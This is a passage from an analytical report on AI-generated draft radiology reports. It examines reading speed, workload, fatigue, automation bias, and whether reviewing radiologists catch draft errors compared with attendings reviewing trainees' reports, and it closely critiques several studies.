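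Without the AI, the radiologists might have spent the extra two seconds searching the lungs again, or hesitating over an image they had already searched. Shin and colleagues favor a version of the second explanation, in which the AI gave radiologists the confidence to decide faster. They didn't check the reports for accuracy, so they can't rule out the first.

The AI also called more X-rays normal in the months when radiologists could see its results (62.6%) than in the other months (55.5%). Its scores appeared on the worklist, so radiologists may have picked out the easy cases. To exclude interruptions, the analysis left out the 12% of readings that took more than 51 seconds, but some of those may have been unusually careful searches. Shin and colleagues also cite a study by E. Y. Kim and colleagues that found a different pattern with the same software in health screening, where reading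 times rose on normal X-rays and fell on abnormal ones.

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reported far larger savings. Eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays with a tool that produced draft text. The tool showed each AI finding as a tag with a heat map and a probability, and the radiologist had to accept or reject every tag. Accepted findings went into a structured report, and the radiologist could add anything else as free text.

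The median time to produce a report fell from two minutes to 12 seconds on the 415 X-rays triaged as normal, and from two minutes to about 68 seconds on X-rays with three or more findings. The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 492 cases (46.7%) and added one in only 33 (3.1%). They agreed with the AI completely in the remaining 539. These counts imply that they both removed and added findings in ten cases.

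Sridharan and colleagues interpret the removals as "active critical appraisal" and the additions as evidence that the radiologists kept making their own assessments. The removals do show that the radiologists didn't accept everything in the drafts. Additions were rare, and there are two very different explanations for this.

One possible explanation for the few additions is that the tool was over-sensitive. If it flagged nearly everything that could be abnormal, the radiologists would have had many findings to remove and hardly any to add. The number of removals is consistent with this. By the tool's rules, an X-ray triaged as normal should have had no AI findings, so all 492 removals would have come from the other 639 X-rays, and the radiologists would have rejected something on 77% of those.

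The other explanation is that the radiologists didn't search the images well enough to find what the tool had left out. The tags took them to each AI finding and required a decision about it, but nothing on the screen pointed to a missing finding, and adding one meant editing the report text. An unhurried radiologist could do that easily, but one finishing normal reports in 12 seconds may not look for anything to add.

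To choose between these explanations, we need to know how many findings the tool left out as well as how many the radiologists added. If the tool left out a visible finding on exactly 33 X-rays, and the radiologists added all 33 findings, no omission survived review. If it left one out on 10% of the X-rays (an invented figure), it made 105 omissions, and the 33 additions would mean that 69% survived. Some of the additions could also have been wrong.

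A twelve-second reading doesn't prove that the radiologists skipped the search, either. Shin's radiologists averaged 13.1 seconds on X-rays the AI rated normal, without seeing the AI results. This shows that experienced radiologists can work at that pace unaided, although the times ran from opening the image to transcribing the report and left out the slowest readings. The two-minute baseline in Singapore may be the more unusual time. The hospital's image archive timed the unaided session, and the AI platform timed the assisted one. The unaided medians and quartiles are nearly all whole minutes, which suggests that the archive recorded times to the minute, while the platform's times are accurate to the second.

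The order of the sessions is also a problem. The assisted session always came second, so the radiologists had already reported every X-ray once. Some may have read faster the second time because they remembered a difficult case or because their decisions no longer affected patients, without any change in how well they searched. Sridharan and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and say that future work should.

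Much of the material needed may already exist, since the same radiologists also reported every X-ray without AI. An independent panel could examine each case where the unaided report contains a finding that the AI-assisted report lacks, using a later CT scan if the patient had one. The best place to start would be the 415 X-rays triaged as normal, because the radiologists could have added a finding to at most 8% of them.

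## Workload, reading speed and fatigue

Radiologists working without AI miss more when they read too fast, and probably when they read many scans in a shift or work through the night. A rushed or tired radiologist might also check a draft less carefully, but most of the evidence for that comes from other tasks. In the closest test, time pressure made pathology experts give AI advice more weight, but it didn't make wrong advice move their assessments across a clinical cutoff more often.

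### Demand for readings

Becker's Hospital Review's *Imaging delays surge as radiology workforce hits limits* reports that the average time from an outpatient scan to its interpretation rose from 2.2 hours in 2014 to 4.6 hours in 2023, based on an analysis of 2.58 million US Medicare imaging studies. Most of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, and radiologists still read most studies on the day of the scan, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that the average rose another 27% in 2024, to 177% above its 2014 level.

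These figures measure how long a scan waits, not how long a radiologist spends on it. A queue grows even when scans arrive only slightly faster than radiologists read them, so the wait can double without the workload doubling. But a growing queue gives radiologists a reason to read faster.

### Faster reading and busier shifts

In one experiment, five attending radiologists each reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal pace and 12 others of similar complexity at twice that pace. They made six major misses in 60 cases at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.03), but it is based on only 22 misses, and the radiologists knew they were reading unnaturally fast. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, in Radiology Business, reports Muroff and Berlin's objection that many papers on this subject generalize from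 small numbers of radiologists and scans.

In two comparisons from routine work, faster reading wasn't linked to more errors. In AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, 27 CT examinations with a discrepancy took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, compared with 25.0 for the control examinations. In a neuroradiology analysis described in Imaging Technology News (2023), errors were more common in examinations that took longer. Neither result shows that rushing is harmless, because a confusing scan takes longer to read and is easier to get wrong, which could hide errors caused by rushing. The experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning scans to a reading speed.

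Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, studied 5,191 CT scans of the bowel that seven radiologists had checked for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Follow-up tests confirmed a polyp in 12.3% of patients whose scan was the radiologist's first of the day, but in only 7.6% of those whose scan was the fifth or later. When radiologists reported a polyp, follow-up confirmed it about 90% of the time, wherever the scan came in the day's order, so the radiologists were probably overlooking polyps in the later scans.

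Radiologists who read more slowly than their colleagues found more polyps, but reading speed can't fully explain why detection declined during the day. Obaro and colleagues found a consistent decline at both hospitals, even though the average time per scan fell during the day at only one of them, from about 20 minutes to 16, and stayed the same at the other. Radiologists may have read some urgent scans first, although both hospitals normally worked in date order.

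The largest study of workload is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Effect of Shift Schedule and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna and colleagues examined 4,294 major discrepancies among 2.9 million examinations at a practice that reads scans remotely. Radiologists read an average of 119 examinations on shifts with a major discrepancy, compared with 68 on all shifts. But a shift of 200 examinations offers ten times as many chances to err as a shift of 20, so shifts with errors would be busier than average even if workload had no effect on accuracy. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average volume of a shift with an error would be:

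> mean + SD² / mean = 67.6 + 60.2² / 67.6 ≈ 121

The observed average of 119 is almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce, so the volume figures are not evidence that a given scan is at greater risk on a busier shift.

Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided this problem by dividing errors by the number of examinations. They found 643 errors in CT and MRI reports from one academic center between 2014 and 2020. The rate was 1.59 errors per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 24 examinations, 2.44 on shifts of 25 to 66, and 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90. (They also compare the 3.03 with a rate of 1.34 on shifts of 19 or fewer and call it 226% higher, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher.)

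The true effect could be smaller or larger. Ivanovic and colleagues chose the cutoffs that best separated the groups, which tends to exaggerate the contrast, and their quality checks caught only a fraction of all errors. But busy shifts may have included more simple scans, which would hide part of the harm. The rate fell to 2.07 on shifts of 91 or more scans, and they attribute this drop to the small number of such shifts.

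An earlier analysis of errors from the same database suggests that overlooked findings are more closely tied to volume than misinterpreted ones. Radiologists had read an average of 49.5 examinations on shifts when they overlooked a finding, and 43.3 on shifts when they saw a finding but misinterpreted it. If the same holds for draft review, heavy shifts would increase the survival of omissions more than that of other errors.

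### Long days and nights

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 40 radiologists and residents on 60 bone examinations, half with fractures, before and after a day of clinical reading. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, review this experiment and three others.

| Task | Readers | Accuracy when rested | Accuracy when tired |
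|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures, before and after a working day | 40 radiologists and residents | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Lung nodules on CT, before and after a working day | 22 residents | 79% | 75% |
| Major fractures on CT, after eight hours' work or rested | 20 radiologists in each group | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Bone X-rays, by day and after a night shift | 12 radiologists and residents | 0.926 | 0.806 |

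The 22 attending radiologists who took the lung nodule test did no worse at the end of the day. An ordinary working day therefore seems to affect experienced readers' performance much less than a night without sleep. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, also found more major discrepancies in examinations that radiologists read overnight in routine work. Long shifts may also increase errors. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues in which residents had major discrepancies in 2% of reports from the last two hours of shifts longer than ten hours, compared with 1% earlier.

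Fatigue can slow radiologists down. In an eye-tracking study described in *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*, readers late in the day looked at the images for longer and took longer to find the fractures. A hospital that checked only for AI drafts that were signed suspiciously quickly could therefore miss its most tired reviewers.

Within a single reading session, fatigue may matter very little. In a randomized trial covering more than a million women in England, pairs of readers checked mammograms in batches of about 35. Half the pairs read each batch in the same order, and the other half read it in opposite orders so that both readers wouldn't be tired when they reached the same woman's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that changing the order made no difference to the number of cancers found. However, AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology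 interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of several datasets in which performance declined most in a session of 100 chest CT scans, with limited time for each scan.

### Competing tasks and the effort of checking

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than it requires. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. A radiologist who reviews drafts between phone calls from the emergency department faces similar competing demands.

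But interruptions don't always make people rely more on automation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on wrong alerts and overlooked prescribing errors that the software hadn't flagged, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made this worse. Perhaps reliance was already so high without interruptions that it had little room to grow. Interruptions may also matter less than how hard it is to check the software's answer.

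Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, support the second explanation. They reviewed earlier experiments and found automation bias even when people had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. They warn that few of the experiments reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

Searching for findings that a draft omits takes far more work than checking the ones it states. A radiologist short of time would save the most by skipping that search, so time pressure should increase the number of missed omissions more than the number of missed false findings. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* mentions reports that automation bias is strongest when the machine labels a case normal. It also suggests that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable,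 they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over.

### Why a better draft may get a weaker check

People miss a target more often when it is rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. They missed it 7%, 16% and 30% of the time, respectively.

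Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service. Including the added cases, about 1% of the service's cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

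The two conditions differed in cancer frequency, but the radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. The radiologists might also have been busier or interrupted more often in the clinic, which could have raised the miss rate there.

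Suppose a hospital replaces a model that makes an error in 10% of drafts with one that makes an error in 1%. A radiologist who reviews 100 drafts a day would then encounter about one error a day instead of about ten. The next table applies Wolfe's miss rates to 1,000 drafts, assuming each contains at most one error.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 100 | 10 |
| Share of errors missed | 16% | 30% |
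| Errors the radiologist catches | 84 | 7 |
| Errors that reach the signed report | 16 | 3 |

The survival rate of errors nearly doubles, but the number of errors in signed reports still falls by about 80%. That number would have fallen by 90% if the radiologist had kept checking as carefully as before. Weaker checking outweighs the benefit of a better model only if the survival rate rises by a larger factor than the model's error rate falls. This could happen with a minor upgrade. For example, if the model's error rate fell from 10% to 8% and the survival rate of errors rose from 16% to just over 20%, patients would be slightly worse off.

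The figures from Wolfe's experiment may not apply to drafts, because his volunteers looked for a visible object, while a draft error is a mismatch between a sentence and an image. A better model's remaining errors could also be harder to spot than the ones it no longer makes, which would raise the share that survives review above 30%. Radiologists can respond only to the errors they notice. In the table, these fall from 84 to 7, so the new model would seem 12 times as reliable as the old one when it was only ten times as reliable.

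Rare errors may have one benefit. In laboratory searches, people who expect few targets also raise fewer false alarms, because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Evans and colleagues' radiologists showed the same tendency, with false alarms on 20% of normal mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the experiment, though that difference could be due to chance. A radiologist who trusts the drafts might likewise delete fewer true findings, which would lower *e*, the rate at which reviewers spoil correct drafts. The new model produces 990 correct drafts per 1,000, so lowering *e* by half a percentage point would prevent about five errors, more than the three that survive review.

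Errors probably also survive review more often in hospitals than in experiments where many of the drafts are wrong, because reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Evans and colleagues mention that showing people a burst of images with many targets can change how they search afterwards. A hospital could similarly give radiologists a short practice set of flawed drafts before a shift.

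### AI advice under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues varied time pressure in their tumor-cell experiment by giving the pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the image blurred after three-quarters of that time, though the experts could still submit an estimate after the countdown ended.

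Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment equally often with and without the countdown. In 19 of 280 assisted estimates in each condition, an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% cutoff followed the AI to the wrong side. Time pressure may still have an effect, because these counts are compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with a rate of 7%. This is a simple calculation that treats the estimates as independent.

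Wrong advice may have pulled the experts further from the truth under time pressure. When they followed it across the cutoff, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, this difference could easily be due to chance. Better evidence comes from all the assisted estimates, in which the experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (*p* = 0.017), on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer).

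These two effects would look different in a radiology report. How often the radiologist leaves the AI's answer in matters most for false findings, while the pull toward that answer matters more for sizes and degrees of severity. For example, a rushed radiologist might change a nodule's measurement from the draft's 14 mm to 12 mm when the correct figure is 9 mm. Someone comparing the draft with the signed report would see a correction, but the measurement would still be 3 mm too large.

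Experts may also be more easily persuaded by AI that repeats their own mistake. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports that experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.60 when it was close to their own and wrong in the same direction, and 0.43 when the two estimates were further apart. A radiologist who mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule might therefore be especially unlikely to reconsider if the draft also reports a nodule there.

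The paper concludes that time pressure weakened this confirmation bias, but the figures don't establish that. They show how the distance between the final estimate and the AI's grew with the distance between the expert's own estimate and the AI's. If an expert always gives the AI the same weight, the relationship is:

> distance from final estimate to AI = (1 − weight) × distance from own estimate to AI

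The multiplier fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. A rise in the AI's weight from 0.35 to 0.44 would produce exactly this change, even if the experts had no confirmation bias. The result is therefore probably another sign that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure.

A ten-second countdown also differs from a long worklist, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. The countdown limits the time for each image, while a radiologist with 80 scans left can spend ten minutes on a difficult one and hurry through the rest. None of the experiments described here varied workload while radiologists edited drafts, so it remains a prediction that a heavy workload makes draft errors, especially omissions, more likely to survive review.

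### Could drafts relieve fatigue?

Supporters of drafting predict the opposite, that radiologists who spend less effort on dictation and formatting should be less tired and have more attention left for the images. Aidoc says First Read is meant to return "capacity to radiologists for higher-value clinical judgment," according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Radiology Today (2026) suggests that AI-supported workflows could ease chronic strain in a profession where 51% report burnout. Neither source offers evidence that drafts have this effect.

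Rosbach's experiment gives the idea slight support. The countdown increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. The AI may have reduced the harm of rushing, but the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.46).

Radiologists won't necessarily use the time they save on dictation to look where the draft is wrong. In the mammography experiment by Gommers and colleagues, AI drew radiologists' attention toward the cancers and away from the rest of the breast. If radiologists used the saved time to study the draft's findings more closely, they would catch more false findings but no more omissions.

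Asking radiologists whether they feel less tired wouldn't settle the question. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians assessed difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with the AI, even when it had led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

A convincing test would have the same radiologists read comparable cases early and late in a shift, with and without drafts, and measure how often they missed findings that the drafts had left out. As an invented example, suppose their miss rate without drafts rose from 20% early in the shift to 26% late. If the rate with drafts rose from 30% to 31%, the drafts would have relieved fatigue, although they would still have made these findings harder to catch. If it rose from 30% to 45%, tired radiologists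 would be relying more on the drafts. Eye tracking could show whether radiologists with drafts spent more time on the parts of the image that the draft didn't mention.

Any relief from AI drafts would also depend on how departments used the time saved. Outpatient waits are nearly three times their 2014 level, so many departments would have good reason to use it for more scans. In Acosta and colleagues' experiment, drafts cut the median reporting time by 24%, which would let a radiologist read about 32% more scans in the same hours, or about 72 in a shift instead of 55. In Ivanovic's data, that increase would move a shift from the group with 2.44 errors per 1,000 examinations to the group with 3.03, though those radiologists worked without drafts.

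## Attending review of trainees' preliminary reports

Northwestern's developers likened a radiologist reviewing an AI draft to an attending physician correcting a trainee's report. Hospitals have long published how often attendings disagree with trainees, but these rates count only the errors that attendings caught. The few studies that offer evidence on what attendings missed have mixed results. A trainee is also easier to supervise than an AI model in several ways, though not all.

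### Review by day and by night

A resident is a doctor in specialist training, and an attending (a consultant in Britain) is the senior radiologist who is responsible for the report. During the day, the two may look at the images together. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) describes the routine at University Hospital Basel. The resident dictates a report, goes over the case with an attending, corrects the text and sends it to a staff radiologist, who edits and signs it.

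At night the resident often works alone. Emergency doctors and surgeons then make treatment decisions from the preliminary report before an attending reviews the scan (Medical Xpress, 2009). In *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* (Friedman, Merman and Chopra, 2013), emergency physicians at a Toronto hospital flagged 28 discrepancies as clinically significant. The attending's correction came an average of 8.6 hours after the preliminary report, and 19 of the 28 patients had left the emergency department by then. AI drafts avoid this danger if the hospital releases them only after a radiologist has signed them.

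### How often attendings disagree with trainees

The rate of disagreement varies widely between hospitals. Diagnostic Imaging reports one of the largest series, from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. Two papers report much smaller series. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* is an audit of CT scans at one hospital, and *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 consecutive nights in Nottingham. The neuroradiology readings in the third row come from *Factors Affecting Attending Agreement with Resident Early Readings*.

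| Trainee reports | Number | Any discrepancy | Clinically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, on call | 612,890 | 0.5% | not given |
| Another on-call database | 141,381 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Neuroradiology, after hours | 21,796 | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Neuroradiology CT, Medical Xpress | 6,852 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| CT, *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* | 1,250 | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| Nottingham, CT and MRI overnight | 993 | 14.5% | 5.6% |

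The smallest series have by far the highest discrepancy rates. The rate in Nottingham is 28 times the rate in Pittsburgh, and differences in how discrepancies were counted probably explain part of the gap. Dean and colleagues went through every overnight report and counted any difference that the consultant had identified, while a large database may record only what a busy attending takes the time to enter. The mix of scans also matters. In *Overnight radiology resident discrepancies at a large pediatric hospital*, Dinh, Yazdani and colleagues (2022) found major discrepancies in 11.2% of MRI reports, 1.8% of CT reports, 0.9% of X-ray reports and 0.6% of ultrasound reports.

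Training level makes little difference to discrepancy rates. In the database of 141,381 examinations, attendings agreed fully with 95.4% of reports by first-year residents and 96.1% by fourth-year residents, and the rate of major discrepancies was about 1% at every level. In Nottingham, the overall discrepancy rate ranged from 12.7% to 17.9% across four training grades, with no trend. Senior residents may read harder scans, which would hide some of their improvement.

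Many discrepancies change the patient's care, but few cause lasting harm. Vincent Mellnick and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis reviewed 1,482 discrepancies, as Radiology Business reported in *Measuring the impact of resident-attending discrepancies in on-call reporting*. Of these, 661 changed the patient's care, or 0.62% of all the examinations. The usual change was a follow-up scan, and 50 patients had surgery or another procedure. Dean and colleagues checked the records of patients with discrepant reports two years later and found no documented harm.

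### Why the rates leave out surviving errors

An attending who overlooks a trainee's mistake signs it, and the two versions of the report then agree. In the notation introduced earlier (*q* for errors in the draft, *s* for the share that survive review, *e* for correct statements that the reviewer spoils), and leaving aside cases where the attending replaces one error with another:

> recorded discrepancy rate = *q*·(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)·*e*

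Suppose that *e* is zero and a department records a discrepancy rate of 2%. Its trainees could be wrong on 2.5% of points while attendings miss a fifth of the errors, which would leave errors on 0.5% of points in the signed reports. The discrepancy rate would also be 2% if trainees were wrong on 10% of points and attendings missed four-fifths of the errors, but the signed reports would then contain errors on 8% of points. If attendings became less careful, the discrepancy rate would fall and the trainees would seem to have improved.

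Attendings aren't always right, either. In the neuroradiology CT series, attendings disagreed with the residents 252 times, but the review confirmed only 226 of these as resident errors. The other 26 might include correct reports that an attending made worse.

A count of edits also can't show whether a draft had few errors or was reviewed less closely. Vosshenrich and colleagues compared 78,625 preliminary reports with the signed versions, word by word. In the two subspecialties that used structured templates, some with normal findings already filled in, staff radiologists changed an average of 0.2 words in the findings section, compared with 2.0 in the subspecialties that used free prose. Vosshenrich and colleagues credit the templates with reducing errors, but staff may have read the templated text less closely.

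### Estimates of what attendings miss

A second radiologist can find errors that review misses by reading the scan without seeing the first report. Researchers who pooled 58 studies of CT reports by trainees and staff found major discrepancies in 2.0% of examinations when the second radiologist could see the first report and in 12.1% when they couldn't. At face value, seeing the report prevents five out of six major disagreements.

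That doesn't mean that five out of six errors survive review, because a disagreement can disappear either when the second radiologist accepts an error or when a correct report saves them from making one. The 12.1% also comes from only five studies, with a confidence interval from 4.4% to 29.4%, and researchers may have chosen harder scans for blinded reading. Even so, blinded readers disagree often enough that a discrepancy rate of 1% or 2% can't include all of the trainees' errors. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, two blinded readings of the same head CT agreed on clinically relevant findings in only 75.6% of cases, although most of the differences did not affect care.

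Another approach starts from errors that someone found after signing and looks at who wrote the report. Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall (2018), in *Trainee radiologist reports as a source of confirmation bias in radiology*, examined 100 errors at a British neuroradiology service. Consultants had checked a trainee's report for 18% of the service's scans and reported the other 82% alone. Yet 52% of the errors were in the checked trainee reports, which makes a checked report about five times as likely to contain a known error:

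> (52 / 18) / (48 / 82) ≈ 4.9

Nanapragasam and colleagues suggest that the trainee's text kept consultants from noticing what it left out. Work outside normal hours cannot fully explain the higher error rate in checked trainee reports. It accounted for 18% of scans and 36% of errors, so by the same calculation those scans were 2.6 times as error-prone as the rest. If timing were the only cause, checked trainee reports could be at most 2.6 times as error-prone as other reports, even if trainees had reported all the out-of-hours scans and nothing else. The trainee's text could explain the remaining difference, but trainees may instead have handled more complicated patients, or the hospital's error meetings may have favored cases with a lesson for trainees.

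A larger study, *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023), found no such effect. It compared 564 examinations with an error to 1,019 without one, matched by radiologist and type of examination, and trainee participation was not significantly associated with error. This is better evidence than the British result because matching removes much of the difference in case mix. It suggests that an attending who works from a trainee's report does about as well as one who works alone. It doesn't establish the survival rate, because even if *s* is high, the errors that good drafts prevent could offset those that survive review. The study also identified errors from colleagues' RADPEER reviews, and a reviewer who sees the signed report may miss what the attending missed.

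Left-right errors seem to survive attending review less often than most errors. In Basel, the words "right" and "left" each changed about once in every 14 reports. Vosshenrich and colleagues cite studies from elsewhere that found a wrong side in about one finished report in 2,000. Some of the Basel changes did not correct a wrong side, since adding or deleting a whole finding also adds or deletes its "left" or "right." Correcting one wrong side takes two changes, a deletion and an addition, so there were at most about seven corrections per 100 reports. If only one in 20 of those was a real mix-up (an invented share), staff corrected 0.37 per 100 reports and about 0.05 remained, for a survival rate of 12%. The true rate could be higher, because these counts leave out wrong sides that nobody noticed.

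### How far an AI model resembles a trainee

An attending who knows that a particular resident overcalls pneumonia can check for it. In a large department, though, attendings may know little about each resident's usual errors. In Nottingham, 48 consultants reviewed the reports of 11 residents over the three weeks, an average of 21 reports per consultant, or about two from each resident. A radiologist might see 21 drafts from one AI model in a morning, and colleagues who use the same model can tell each other about the errors they find. But they will mostly learn about false findings, and what they learn may no longer apply after the model's next update.

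A resident can also tell the attending that they were unsure about a case. The attending can ask what the resident saw and whether the patient had a fever, and a hesitant answer is a reason to look again. The drafting systems described so far give the reviewer a finished text whose hedges are a poor guide to its errors. The difference is smaller in overnight review, because the resident may have gone home by the time the attending opens the scan.

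Trainees and models make some of the same mistakes. Of the 56 discrepancies in Nottingham that could have changed patient management, 45 were findings that the resident had not mentioned, and omissions also made up most of the excess errors in the Mayo Clinic's AI drafts. The consultants caught those 45, so reviewers can catch omissions, but that count does not show how many others they missed. Attendings also know from years of experience what beginners overlook. In neuroradiology, residents missed hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain), new bleeding and new strokes more often than the more senior fellows did, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Few attendings have seen a resident describe a subtle fracture correctly and then cite a CT scan that the resident never received, as a model may do.

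Correction is supposed to make residents better at reporting. A tool built in Basel shows them every change in color, and *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated drafting and correction as the traditional way to learn reporting. But the discrepancy rates are nearly flat across training years, so it isn't safe to assume that trainee drafts improve quickly. An AI model doesn't learn from an edit unless someone retrains it, and if a developer retrains it on signed reports, it also learns from the errors that survived review.

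The biggest practical difference may be volume. Nottingham's residents produced about 47 reports a night, and about six an hour at the busiest time. Northwestern's model needs three seconds per draft, which would allow 1,200 an hour. A resident's pace limits how many reports the attending has to check, but with AI the only limit is how fast the radiologist signs.

A model's speed also lets a hospital measure its error rate before any patient depends on it. In one US program, attendings scored an average of 2,746 reports per graduating resident over the whole of residency. At a major discrepancy rate of 1%, each resident would have about 27 serious errors, too few to estimate reliably how often the resident misses any one condition. Northwestern's model could draft 2,746 reports in under two and a half hours, and researchers could rerun the same cases after each update. They would still need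 a reliable way to check the findings, such as later CT scans, or the measured error rate would miss the same errors as the discrepancy rate.

### A trial with a junior and a senior reviewer

In some hospitals, a trainee could review an AI draft before an attending does. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested this arrangement at three Chinese hospitals with Janus-Pro-CXR, a model small enough to run on a laptop. They randomly assigned 20 residents with one to three years' experience to work with or without its drafts. For each of 296 patients, one resident from each group wrote a report, and senior radiologists then reviewed and revised the reports before release.

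Five experienced radiologists scored the residents' reports.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Report quality (out of 5) | 4.12 | 4.36 |
| Agreement score | 4.14 | 4.30 |
| Time per report | 147.6 s | 120.6 s |

The quality scores also varied less with AI (a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of 0.80), so the drafts may have helped most with the weakest reports. However, at least three of the five graders preferred the AI-assisted report for only 54.3% of patients, which is compatible with no real preference.

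Bai and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.28 for the gain in quality. That is too narrow for 296 pairs of scores with so much spread, unless the two scores for each patient were almost perfectly correlated. An interval this narrow would make sense if the analysis treated the five graders' ratings as separate cases. Each group also had just ten residents, so one or two unusually weak ones in the group without AI could account for part of the difference. An analysis that pairs reports by patient doesn't allow for this.

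The residents with AI diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, and those without it in 36.1%. Both groups reported on the same patients, so the difference is about 48 people. Bai and colleagues think the AI made residents more confident, and give the example of "possible bilateral bronchitis" becoming "bilateral bronchitis." The residents with AI may have recognized pneumonia that the others missed, or accepted false findings from the drafts. Bai and colleagues don't report how many of the extra diagnoses were correct. Greater confidence may also make the senior's job harder, because a resident's "possible" helps the senior decide where to look.

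A second reviewer should still remove some of the errors that get past the first. If 40% of draft errors survived each review and the two reviews were independent, 16% would reach the signed report. But the errors that survive the resident are likely to be the deceptive ones. Suppose that half of the errors are easy, with a 10% chance of surviving any review, and half are hard, with a 70% chance. The average for one review is again 40%, but 25% now survive both:

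> (0.10² + 0.70²) / 2 = 0.25

The resident can also introduce new errors, and the AI's sentences and the resident's look alike in the report the attending reviews. An attending who assumes the resident has checked everything may check less.

Bai and colleagues did not estimate any of these quantities. They scored the residents' reports, not the signed ones, and did not count how many of the AI's errors the residents removed or how many then got past the seniors. A surviving error could even raise the agreement score. Seniors had signed the reference reports, apparently after seeing the residents' versions, so a false pneumonia that both the resident and the senior accepted would count as agreement. If the same senior saw both reports for a patient, the one written without AI was also a safeguard that an ordinary hospital wouldn't have.

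Bai and colleagues leave it to future research to study AI drafts that go directly to senior radiologists. They also suggest that AI could spare seniors some revisions, but fewer revisions could equally mean that seniors were missing more errors. To tell which, researchers would need to keep the AI draft, the resident's version and the signed report for each patient, and have a panel that had seen none of these reports establish the correct findings.

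### Learning by editing

Residents who edit AI drafts get less practice writing reports from scratch. They may also get less useful correction. When a resident working unaided misses a nodule, the attending's edit exposes the gap in skill, but if the AI draft already mentions the nodule, nobody finds out whether the resident would have seen it.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI drafting slows residents' learning. The Janus-Pro-CXR trial measured residents' reports while they had the AI's help, but did not test whether they later read X-rays better or worse without it. Verdone and colleagues studied a different use of AI, in which residents still wrote their own drafts. GPT-4o compared 5,000 of these drafts with the attendings' final breast imaging reports and listed omitted key findings as an error in 28%. In a smaller test on 100 pairs, attendings and residents rated its feedback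 helpful in 87% of evaluations. With this approach, residents still practice drafting, and the AI provides feedback that overstretched attendings tend to skip.

Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, proposes that trainees form their own reading before they open the AI's, and write one line whenever they reject the AI's reading or change their own because of it. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a year of such notes would show where a tool fails in a particular department. The notes would also preserve what the resident thought before seeing the draft, which is lost when only the draft and signed report are compared.

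## Time savings in controlled reader studies
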